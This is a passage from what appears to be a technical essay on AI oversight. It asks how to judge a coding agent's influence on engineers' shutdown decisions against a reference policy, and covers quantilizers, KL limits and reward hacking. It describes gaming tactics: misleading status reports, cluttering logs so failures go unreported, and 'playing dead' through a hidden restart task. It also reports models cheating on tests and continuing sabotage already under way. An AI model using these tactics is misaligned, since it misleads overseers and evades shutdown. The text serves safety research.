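Appealing to the default doesn't help with a script that nobody would otherwise have used, because its designers picked it. A difference from the default also isn't a fault in itself. To conclude that a new agent interferes improperly because engineers stop it less often, designers have to assume that the old stop rate was acceptable. Without that assumption, they can still detect changes and investigate the large ones, but they can't treat an added influence of zero as a pass. Carroll and colleagues, who also define influence as a difference from what would happen under inaction, warn that the natural course of events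 isn't guaranteed to be good.

### An offer or a threat

Philosophers have argued about a very similar choice since Robert Nozick published his essay *Coercion* in 1969. He held that people coerce others with threats, not with offers. A threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than some baseline if they refuse. Nozick called this baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

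Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes Nozick's best-known case. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day, the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer if we compare it with what usually happens, because the slave stands to gain. It is a threat if we compare it with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns the slave.

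The same thing happens when a reference policy routinely plays down its faults. Suppose engineers stopped last year's agent on 30 of 100 nights with faults, but would have stopped it on 60 if it had reported them plainly. The new agent plays down its faults a little less, and they stop it on 45.

| Baseline | Stops in 100 flawed runs | New agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happened: last year's reports | 30 | +15 points |
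| What should have happened: plain reports | 60 | −15 points |

If last year's agent is the reference, the new agent easily passes a one-sided test. Like the slave, the engineers are treated better than usual but worse than they should be.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands a disagreeable task as well. The addict prefers the usual sale to what morality requires, which we can suppose is no sale at all. The baseline this time is therefore the usual sale, and the proposal is a threat because it leaves the addict worse off than that.

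For the coding agent, Nozick's rule seems to favour plain reports as the baseline, since few people want to be misled. But an engineer who has grown used to undisturbed nights may prefer reassuring reports, and the rule then selects a baseline that experience with the old agent has corrupted.

Relying on preferences can go wrong in other ways. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preference matters when the two baselines differ, it should also matter when they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion objects that people can prefer almost anything. Workers might like to be paid for doing nothing, and on Gorr's view an employer who proposed to fire idle workers would be coercing them. Similarly, if an engineer would rather never make a decision at three in the morning, every accurate warning would count as interference.

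### Choosing between the two baselines

In Alan Wertheimer's account, a threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. If we applied this kind of moral baseline to the coding agent, the standard would be plain reporting, however badly earlier agents had reported.

Kiener notes that opponents say moral accounts like this one are circular and make the concept of coercion redundant. Zimmerman makes the redundancy objection in a dispute about whether capitalists coerce workers into low-paid jobs. Zimmerman asks "who would care" whether capitalism is coercive if people first had to settle whether it is just.

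Step 5 of the objection is the same complaint about reference policies. It is less damaging there, because designers can judge the reference once, on a few hundred reports, and then compare thousands of the agent's later reports with it. The wage dispute involved only one question, which the moral judgement had already settled.

Zimmerman proposed a test that doesn't depend on prior rights and wrongs. An offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other from a better starting position. Suppose one factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. A rival owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. By this test, only the kidnapper coerces the man, though both owners exploit him.

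Designers could similarly ask whether the coding agent removed information that the engineer would otherwise have had. Deleting failures from the test log would count as interference, whatever the reference policy does. But Zimmerman's test excuses someone who merely doesn't help, and coding agents often mislead by leaving things out. Zimmerman also found that some cases depend on intention, which stop rates wouldn't reveal. For example, a prosecutor who brings a serious charge only to frighten the accused into a plea bargain coerces them, while one who believes in the charge doesn't.

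Other philosophers dropped the baseline. Joel Feinberg looked at how much pressure a proposal puts on someone, and Scott Anderson at whether one person has the power to enforce decisions about what another does. *SHAPE* (2023) similarly treats influence by AI systems and other agents as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrongful, and tries to list those properties. A company could write a short list for status reports that forbids false statements, threats and deleted test results. The company could then reject a bad reference without comparing it with anything, but the list wouldn't catch misleading emphasis.

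*Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches by first identifying coercion in neutral terms and then judging how much it matters. Its reasons are that a moral definition of coercion will persuade only people who already accept its premise, and that a neutral one would make coercion appear everywhere.

This seems the best way to handle a reference policy. Designers can measure the difference without calling it improper, then decide separately whether it is. They may also need more than one baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. In the example above, a manager would need the +15 to judge whether the upgrade made reporting worse, and the −15 to judge whether the engineers are properly informed.

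### Vigilance, obedience and caution

To avoid the circularity, designers need a requirement that doesn't mention a reference policy. Carey and Everitt provide one that combines obedience, vigilance and caution. An obedient agent shuts down when asked, and a vigilant overseer asks whenever stopping looks better than continuing, given what the overseer knows. Caution means that if the agent shuts down, people can expect an outcome at least as good as some neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

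Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves people with an expected outcome of at least zero. A vigilant overseer asks for a stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient agent complies, so the agent continues only when continuing looks at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is worth at least zero.

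The requirement isn't circular, because vigilance concerns results. Influence is acceptable if the engineer still asks for a stop when stopping is better. Designers need to make a value judgement about lost refunds and broken payments, but they can make it without deciding which ways of influencing engineers are proper.

To see what the requirement covers, suppose the code is sound on 70% of nights and flawed on 30%. Letting the agent finish is worth 10 points to the company if the code is sound and −20 if it is flawed. Stopping is worth 0.

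| Report | What the engineer does | Average value per night | Is the engineer vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States plainly whether there is a flaw | Stops the flawed runs | 7 points | Yes |
| States any flaw, but in a soothing tone | Stops nothing | 1 point | No |
| "Work on schedule", every night | Stops nothing | 1 point | Yes |

The soothing report fails because the engineer has the information and doesn't act on it. The empty report does just as much damage, but the engineer counts as vigilant because letting the agent run is the right decision given what they know. They know only that the average night is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point.

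Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. The empty report suggests that their formal definition is weaker than this claim. A stricter definition would require the engineer to ask for a stop whenever someone who had read the full record should ask for one. No engineer could read the full record every night, but experimenters who plant a flaw already know what the record contains.

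Even an agent that meets all three conditions could manipulate people about other things. Carey and Everitt give the example of one that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Its overall effect is good, so a vigilant person wouldn't ask it to stop.

Applying vigilance and caution still requires some knowledge of what the human values. If designers took this knowledge from the reference policy, for instance by treating the failures it reports as the ones that matter, the choice of reference would again be circular. They can avoid this by testing only clear cases. Nobody wants refunds to go to the wrong accounts, so a reference that sends them there fails the test if engineers keep running it, whatever else they value.

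### Comparing people's prospects with the agent off

A related requirement, non-obstruction, depends less on knowing people's true values. Turner proposed it as an underlying reason to want AI systems that accept correction. It compares how well people can expect to do with the agent on and with it off, for a range of things they might want.

In Carey and Everitt's version, an agent is non-obstructive if, for every set of values in the range, people can expect to do at least as well as they would if the agent shut down. The definition allows for the fact that people with different values may behave differently. A company could imagine one engineer who cares most about speed, another who cares most about accuracy, and a third who wants nobody to touch the payment system. If the agent ignores the third engineer's order to stop, it is obstructive, even if the other two are happy with its work.

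Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that leaves the person vigilant. The result does not cover an engineer whose new values make them stop paying attention.

Non-obstruction does use a baseline, which is the agent being off. It compares how well people fare with the agent on and off, and how well they fare is defined even if the agent never runs. The agent can still manipulate this baseline by making itself indispensable, as with the half-converted payment system. Caution prevents this by requiring shutdown to be at least as good as the neutral level. Someone has to choose that level, but the state of the payment system before the agent started is a sensible choice that doesn't depend on any view about influence.

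Carroll and colleagues propose a similar requirement for systems that change what people want. The person must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the unconverted Bob objects to seeing any conspiracy theories. If a company applied this rule strictly, it might have no useful reference left, because a hurried engineer and an anxious one would disagree about almost any report.

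### Which circularity is fatal

The objection is fatal when a reference policy's only support comes from comparisons with other references. Suppose the company trusts the new agent because it matches last year's, and last year's because it matched the one before. If the earliest agent misled engineers, every later one can mislead them equally and pass. The objection is just as damaging when the only support is approval from people whom the reference has influenced. (Designers who knowingly choose a lenient reference are a separate problem.)

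In other cases, the objection means only that the reference needs separate support. Designers can plant flaws that clearly call for a stop, recruit some engineers who have never worked with the reference, and check the reference's reports for forbidden conduct. They can run these tests without assuming that the reference's influence is proper.

Designers should run the same tests on the agent, as step 5 suggests. But clear cases are limited and expensive to test, and most of the agent's reports will concern situations with no agreed right answer. The reference is useful in those situations as long as it behaves as well there as it did in the tests. This assumption could be false, but it isn't circular, and designers can gather evidence for it. They can read the rules in the template script that would apply, but they have to keep testing last year's agent or a base model in new situations.

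## How far the agent may depart from the reference

Measuring added influence directly takes hundreds of test runs with human readers, which many situations will never get. In those situations, designers can instead keep the agent's whole behaviour close to the reference policy's. If the reference almost never misleads the engineer, an agent that behaves in nearly the same way should rarely mislead the engineer either.

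How often an agent can interfere with its own shutdown while staying "close" to the reference depends on what "close" means. Suppose the reference is last year's agent, which misleads the engineer about a serious flaw in one run out of 1,000. Under some limits, the new agent could mislead the engineer in at most 1% of runs. Under others, it could do so in every run.

### Picking from the reference's best actions

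The agent could draw ten reports from the reference policy and send the one that best serves its goal. If each report has a 0.1% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one of the ten is misleading is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The agent would therefore mislead the engineer only about 1% of the time, even if a misleading report always served its goal better than an honest one.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer follows a more general version of this rule. It ranks the actions the reference might take by how well they serve the agent's goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it discards the worst nine-tenths of the reference's behaviour and multiplies the probability of the rest by ten. If the reference misleads the engineer with probability *p*, the quantilizer does so with probability at most *p*/*q*, which is 1% when *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1.

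The same reasoning covers harms that nobody has thought of. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm from relying on the reference. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other rule serves the agent's goal better within the same limit. Under the tenfold limit, a rule that made any action more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference would exceed the limit if that action were the only harmful one. The best rule therefore raises the most useful actions to ten times their reference probability and drops the others.

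*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected it. An agent that searches hard for the best-scoring apple, however, might find only bad ones. The comparison assumes that most of the heap is sound. If last year's agent misled the engineer in a tenth of runs, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could mislead them in every run.

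Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when they make many choices in a row. Suppose the coding agent sends eight hourly messages and picks each one from the better half of what the reference might send. Each choice can double the probability of a soothing message, so a night of eight soothing messages can become 2⁸ = 256 times as likely. If the reference produces such a night once in 1,000 runs, the agent could produce one in about 26% of runs. Applying the rule once, to a whole night of messages, would limit this to 0.2%. But designers would have to simulate many nights of the reference's work, and the agent could never do better than the best of them.

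The guarantee can also fail when large benefits offset large harms in the reference's average. Suppose last year's agent occasionally misled the engineer and occasionally gave a warning that saved the company, so on average it did no harm. A quantilizer that ranks reports by how quickly the job gets finished might keep the misleading reports and discard the warnings. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizers offer the best guarantee only when there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its score suggests; without that limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

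Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop and playing pinball. In all three, agents that simply maximised the reward exploited its faults and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with a program that only imitated human players, a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two tasks.

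*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, doubts that making agents optimise less strongly in general is worthwhile, because it argues that this restricts all of an agent's planning, useful or harmful, and so reduces performance too much. This is a serious objection when a company has bought a coding agent because it programs better than earlier ones.

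### Limiting the distance between policies

Designers can instead let the agent choose any policy within a maximum distance of the reference. Two common measures of this distance, chi-squared divergence and KL divergence, compare how likely each possible run is under the two policies.

KL divergence measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour gives, on average, that it came from the agent rather than the reference. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of a run's probability under the agent to its probability under the reference, minus one, with the average taken over the agent's behaviour. A run 1,000 times likelier under the agent than under the reference counts as ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in KL and 999 in chi-squared, so chi-squared penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference much more heavily.

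We can see what each limit allows by sorting the runs into those that mislead the engineer and those that don't. This sorting can't increase either divergence, so any limit on the whole policy also applies to the two groups. Let *p* = 0.001 be the reference's probability of misleading the engineer, and *x* the agent's.

For a chi-squared divergence of at most 1,

(*x* − *p*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] ≤ 1

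so *x* can be at most 0.001 + √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.033, or 3.3%.

For a KL divergence of at most 1 nat,

*x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln[(1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)] ≤ 1

This has no closed-form solution, but the left side is 0.99 when *x* = 0.22, so the limit is about 22%. When *x* = 1, the left side becomes ln(1/*p*) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. An agent allowed to depart from the reference by about 6.9 nats can therefore mislead the engineer every time.

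| Limit on the agent | Reference misleads once in 1,000 runs | Reference misleads once in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| KL divergence that allows certainty | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |

Making the reference a thousand times safer cuts the quantilizer's figure a thousandfold but only slightly more than halves the figure for 1 nat.

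The three limits in the table are not equally strict. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the reference. An agent limited only by that chi-squared divergence could mislead the engineer in 9.6% of runs, and one limited only by that KL divergence could do so in 43%. The quantilizer stays at 1% because it can't concentrate its whole departure from the reference on one rare action.

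In practice, developers often subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead of setting a fixed limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under a KL penalty of strength β:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

The agent's probability of giving a response *y* is proportional to the reference's probability, π₀(*y*), multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward *R*(*y*). Suppose the reference misleads the engineer in 0.1% of runs, and doing so earns exactly one point more than every other response. The agent will mislead the engineer in 0.7% of runs if β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.5, in 13% if it is 0.2 and in 96% if it is 0.1. These rates depend on the extra reward divided by β, so a penalty that works when misleading the engineer earns little extra reward can fail when it earns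 more.

### Why closeness protects the shutdown decision poorly

These limits work best against actions the reference policy rarely takes. But stopping the agent is not rare, and the agent can change how often it happens without doing anything unusual.

Suppose the engineer stops last year's agent in 30% of runs, depending entirely on which report it writes. The new agent could send only the kinds of report that don't lead to a stop, in their usual relative proportions. The reference might have written any of these reports, and the KL divergence would be only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats, yet the engineer would never stop the new agent. A quantilizer could do the same, since the top tenth of reports may all keep the agent running.

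To guarantee that the stop rate falls from 30% to no lower than 25%, designers would need a KL limit of about 0.006 nats for the whole night. An agent kept that close to last year's agent would hardly be worth training. Designers should measure added influence directly when they can, and use a limit on distance mainly to prevent rare and extreme behaviour such as sabotaging the off-switch.

### How small changes add up

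The limits above apply to a whole run, but developers often measure distance one step at a time, and a small average difference per step can add up to a large total. An agent that differs from the reference by 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 steps differs by 10 nats over the run. That is enough for the agent to do something in every run that the reference does only once in about 22,000 runs.

Small departures from the reference at each step can add up to a large one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so a trained policy can learn to give slightly less than the reference at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range, which would almost never happen under the reference.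 A coding agent could similarly make each of its hourly messages slightly more cheerful than last year's agent would have, until the engineer stopped reading them.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there over a whole run. Two insulin policies that give similar doses can have very different occupancy measures, because one of them leaves the patient's glucose dangerously high most of the time.

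### A guarantee for imperfect rewards

Designers usually train an agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars are meant to improve traffic on a motorway. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds are associated with shorter journeys. But a policy trained only on speed blocks the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

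The researchers call this reward hacking, which they define as optimising a proxy and ending up with a worse true result than the reference policy. The proxy must be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward in situations the reference visits. If the correlation is *r*, their Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for the agent's true improvement:

[*J*(π, *R*) − *J*(π₀, *R*)] / σ_R ≥ (1/*r*) × { [*J*(π, *R̃*) − *J*(π₀, *R̃*)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − *r*²) χ²] }

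Here *J* is a policy's average reward, π is the agent and π₀ is the reference. *R* is the true reward, *R̃* is the proxy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the reference. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus a penalty for departing from the reference, with that difference divided by the correlation.

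For example, suppose engineers' ratings are the proxy, the true reward is how well informed the engineers are, and the correlation is 0.8. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the amount subtracted from the rise in ratings is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. If the agent's ratings rise by 0.9 standard deviations, engineers must be better informed by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the ratings rise by only 0.5, the minimum is negative, so engineers might be worse informed than before.

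To use the theorem, designers have to know the correlation, which requires some way to measure the true reward in the reference's own runs. The agent must also never do anything the reference would never do, since even one such action makes the divergence infinite. This rules out the template script as the reference, because it writes exactly one report for each test log, and changing a single word would make the agent's divergence infinite. A script may be the best reference for comparing stop rates, but this method needs a reference whose behaviour varies, such as an earlier agent or a base model.

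### Results from five simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from a reference policy in traffic control, a pandemic, insulin treatment, chatbot training and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In each setting, they trained policies on a faulty proxy reward, with and without the penalties, and then measured the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and each penalty column gives the best result among the versions they tried.

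| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on action differences | Penalty on occupancy differences | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not tested |
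| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy always did worse than the reference. In the glucose test, penalising differences in actions prevented the disaster but gave no gain over the reference. Penalising differences in occupancy gave most of the gain available from training on the true reward. The two penalties are equivalent for the chatbot because each conversation in that test was a single response. The researchers expect them to differ for agents that use tools or talk over many turns, such as the coding agent.

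The table makes both kinds of penalty look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which designers who need a proxy can't measure. Some versions of the occupancy penalty also did badly. For example, one that compared only the situations visited, using chi-squared divergence, barely improved on the reference policy in the traffic environment.

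Nobody can calculate occupancy differences exactly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated them by training a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. If that network fails to detect a difference, the agent receives no penalty for it.

Occupancy measures pose a further problem for shutdown because they average over the whole run, and the report may be a single step. Suppose a night has 1,000 steps, one of which is the final report. The reference misleads the engineer once in 1,000 nights, so misleading reports make up a millionth of its steps. An agent that misled the engineer every night would raise this to a thousandth. If nothing else changed, the chi-squared divergence would be (0.001 − 0.000001)²/0.000001, or about 1. The limit that allows the agent to mislead the engineer on 3.3% of nights when applied to whole runs would therefore allow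 it to do so every night when applied to occupancy measures. Designers should apply a separate limit to the steps that matter most, such as status reports and responses to a stop order.

### When the reference is only a copy

So far, the reference has been the policy that designers trust. But often designers trust how people would act and have only a model that imitates those people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell found that an agent can then stay close to the model while departing very far from what the people would do.

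Suppose a company's engineers never hide a flaw, but a model trained on their reports would hide one once in 1,000 runs. The model is excellent by the standard used in training, because the KL divergence from the engineers to the model is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. An agent that also hides flaws once in 1,000 runs has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineers, because it does something they never do. If designers allow the agent 1 nat of divergence from the model, it can hide flaws in up to 22% of runs.

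A copy leaves this kind of gap because a careful learner can't rule out everything it hasn't seen. Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal learner that considers every program that could be producing the engineers' behaviour. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and drops programs whose predictions fail.

Their main theorem concerns the first time that some event happens, such as the payment system's first night of handling a new currency. The proof works like this:

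1. Take any program that has predicted the engineers well so far.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until the new event, then switches to whatever earns the agent nearly the highest possible reward.
3. Both have made the same predictions up to now, so the learner has no evidence against the variant. It has less weight only because its program is longer.
4. The extra length is small if the event and the goal are easy to describe. If it is 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight.
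5. The copy therefore gives the high-reward behaviour at least a small probability, and the agent can make it certain at a limited cost. For 20 bits, this is at most 20 × 0.69, or about 14 nats.

In the theorem's terms, a policy exists that earns more than any chosen value *v* below the maximum, with a KL divergence from the copy of at most a fixed multiple of

*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ)

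*K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something. *U* is the agent's goal, *E* is the new event, and *v*ξ is the chosen value multiplied by the probability that the copy gave to the history so far. The constant *d* covers the code that searches for a good policy and switches to it.

This expression doesn't include the engineers' actual behavior or the amount of training data. The limit would be the same even if the engineers never disabled an off-switch. More data makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. A company that collects ten times as many reports therefore can't safely relax its KL limit by much.

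They do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse. A limit of 0.1 on that measure would allow an agent to hide flaws in 10% of runs even if the reference never hid any. A finite KL limit at least prevents the agent from doing anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

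### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, a base model from 2023. One copy of the model played a student. An agent played the teacher and earned a reward from 0 to 1 for each student reply, based on how positive it sounded. The base model, without further training, was also the reference for the teacher.

An ordinary KL penalty didn't work. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a good enough strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built the agent so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

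With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. Most of its departure from the reference came at the start, because after a few silent turns the reference was also likely to stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent could not make silence certain, but it used nearly all of them to make silence more likely.

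A language model acting as judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without increasing the budget, silence became more common for the 20-nat agent and stayed about as common for the 10-nat agent. Developers who look only at the average KL divergence per word would judge the longer conversations too favorably.

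The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the human writers whose text Mixtral imitates.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem requires a behaviour to be simple because it earns a high reward. Silence earned a high reward, but that wasn't why it was simple. The ideal learner in the theorem is impossible to build, and the paper acknowledges that the systems it tested were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Current models are far more capable than Mixtral, but it is unclear whether this makes them better copies with fewer gaps or makes the agents trained from them better at finding the gaps that remain.

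### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary copy with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic copy keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the engineers' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those explanations. The remaining probability is the chance that the copy asks a person for help.

| What the report does | Explanation A | Explanation B | Ordinary copy (average) | Pessimistic copy (lowest) |
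|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every failure | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Summarises the failures | 10% | 27% | 18.5% | 10% |
| Hides the flaw | 0% | 3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Asks for help | – | – | – | 20% |

An agent can increase the 1.5% probability that the ordinary copy gives, but not a probability of zero. If the true explanation is in the set, the pessimistic copy never gives an action more probability than the engineers would, so a policy within a given KL budget of this copy is also within that budget of the engineers. By keeping more explanations, designers can make the set as likely as they want to include the true one, but the copy will then ask for help more often.

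The requests for help become rarer over time. An earlier result by Cohen and colleagues shows that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. Still, someone has to be available to answer. The requests will also cluster in unfamiliar situations, so the coding agent may need help at three in the morning on the night a new currency is introduced. Requests also influence the shutdown decision, since an engineer who gets five of them may decide to stop the agent.

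No one yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might miss the same explanation. They also accept that any method that keeps an agent close to human behaviour may prevent it from reaching the highest performance. People can often recognise a good result, such as a fast and reliable payment system, even if it came from steps no engineer would have taken. A limit on behaviour would rule out some of those steps along with the harmful ones.

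### Whether developers still penalise distance

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, but training methods published in 2025 and 2026 are more varied.

Many developers still penalise a model for departing from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says they use this penalty for reasoning models as well as chatbots. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed reference policy, the model as it was before that stage of training. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the penalty as typical but awkward, because it can keep a model from reaching the best policy, but removing it often leads to incoherent text.

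Other developers weaken or drop the penalty for departing from the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the two processors used didn't have enough memory to hold both the model and its reference.

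A third approach penalises distance from a recent version of the model being trained. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used this in experiments that started from scratch and so had no earlier model to compare with. When the researchers removed the penalty from a standard training method and gave rewards only at the end of a task, errors increased as training went on. This kind of penalty keeps each update small but doesn't limit the total distance from where training began. The same problem arises when designers repeatedly replace a reference policy.

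All of these developers use the penalty to keep training stable and text coherent, and none designed it to protect an overseer's decisions. The reference is usually the model that the training stage started from, and nobody has checked how that model influences shutdown. Designers who want a limit that protects an overseer's decisions therefore can't assume that ordinary training provides one. Companies may also train their commercial models differently from these published methods.

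### Whether accepting shutdown carries over

If the reference policy doesn't resist shutdown, an agent close to it might not resist either. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies the related question of whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one.

The first result covers agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose every policy within a certain margin of the best one reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin reaches shutdown in at most *N* + 1 steps on average.

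This holds only if the new environment has no state that closely resembles shutdown but allows escape. Gunter and colleagues call using such a state "playing dead". For example, the coding agent might close its main program but leave behind a scheduled task with a small chance of restarting it each hour. The researchers prove that adding such a state can lead every nearly optimal policy to avoid real shutdown forever, even though the change would look tiny to someone comparing the two environments.

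Their second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, whose inputs change slightly. The probability of shutdown can then fall only at a limited rate, but the limit becomes much weaker for agents that run for a long time. It depends on a number λ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the agent takes many steps to reach shutdown. With a single shutdown state, the limit is

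[1/(1 − λ)] × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)]

This is 110 when λ is 0.9 and 10,100 when it is 0.99. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. Their definition also counts an agent as safe if it resists for a while and shuts down later, but a late shutdown would not help an engineer whose refund code goes live at six.

Neither result compares two policies in the same environment. The researchers suggest measuring the KL divergence between a base model and its fine-tuned version as future work. The calculation for misleading reports gives a rough answer. If the reference resists a stop order in 1% of runs, an agent within 0.1 nats of it over the whole run can resist in at most about 8% of runs, and an agent within 1 nat in at most about 36%.

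## How the comparison can be gamed, and what guards against it

A tolerance on added influence and a limit on distance both rely on a fair comparison between the agent and the reference policy. The agent may gain from a flaw in the comparison, and a company keen to release the agent may gain from a lenient one. Either can benefit without planning to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and people with several defensible options tend to prefer the convenient one.

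Current models often game tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found that every model in one of its analyses sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. More capable models weren't clearly more or less likely to cheat.

### Moving into situations where the reference behaves badly

Suppose the reference policy is last year's agent, which leaves failed tests out of its report in 1% of runs with ordinary logs, but in 40% of runs where thousands of routine messages clutter the logs. Designers start the comparison when the report is due and give both policies the same logs. A new agent can fill the logs with routine messages the night before, then write exactly what the reference would write from those cluttered logs. Its added influence is zero, even though it leaves out failed tests in 40% of runs, compared with 1% for the reference with ordinary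 logs.

If the engineer stops 60% of flawed runs when the report mentions the failures and 10% when it doesn't, cluttering the logs cuts the stop rate from 59.5% to 40%.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar weakness in baselines that restart at every step and so ignore everything the agent did earlier. With such a baseline, the car in Krakovna's driving example has no reason to brake, and an agent that accidentally cluttered the logs would have no reason to tidy them.

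Tests of real models suggest that a model's conduct can depend heavily on what has already happened. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, never began to sabotage safety research unprompted, but when sabotage was already under way, it continued at roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. A reference policy like this would show no misconduct in tests where none had already begun. An agent could begin the misconduct itself, and a comparison that started later would treat some of the continuation as normal.

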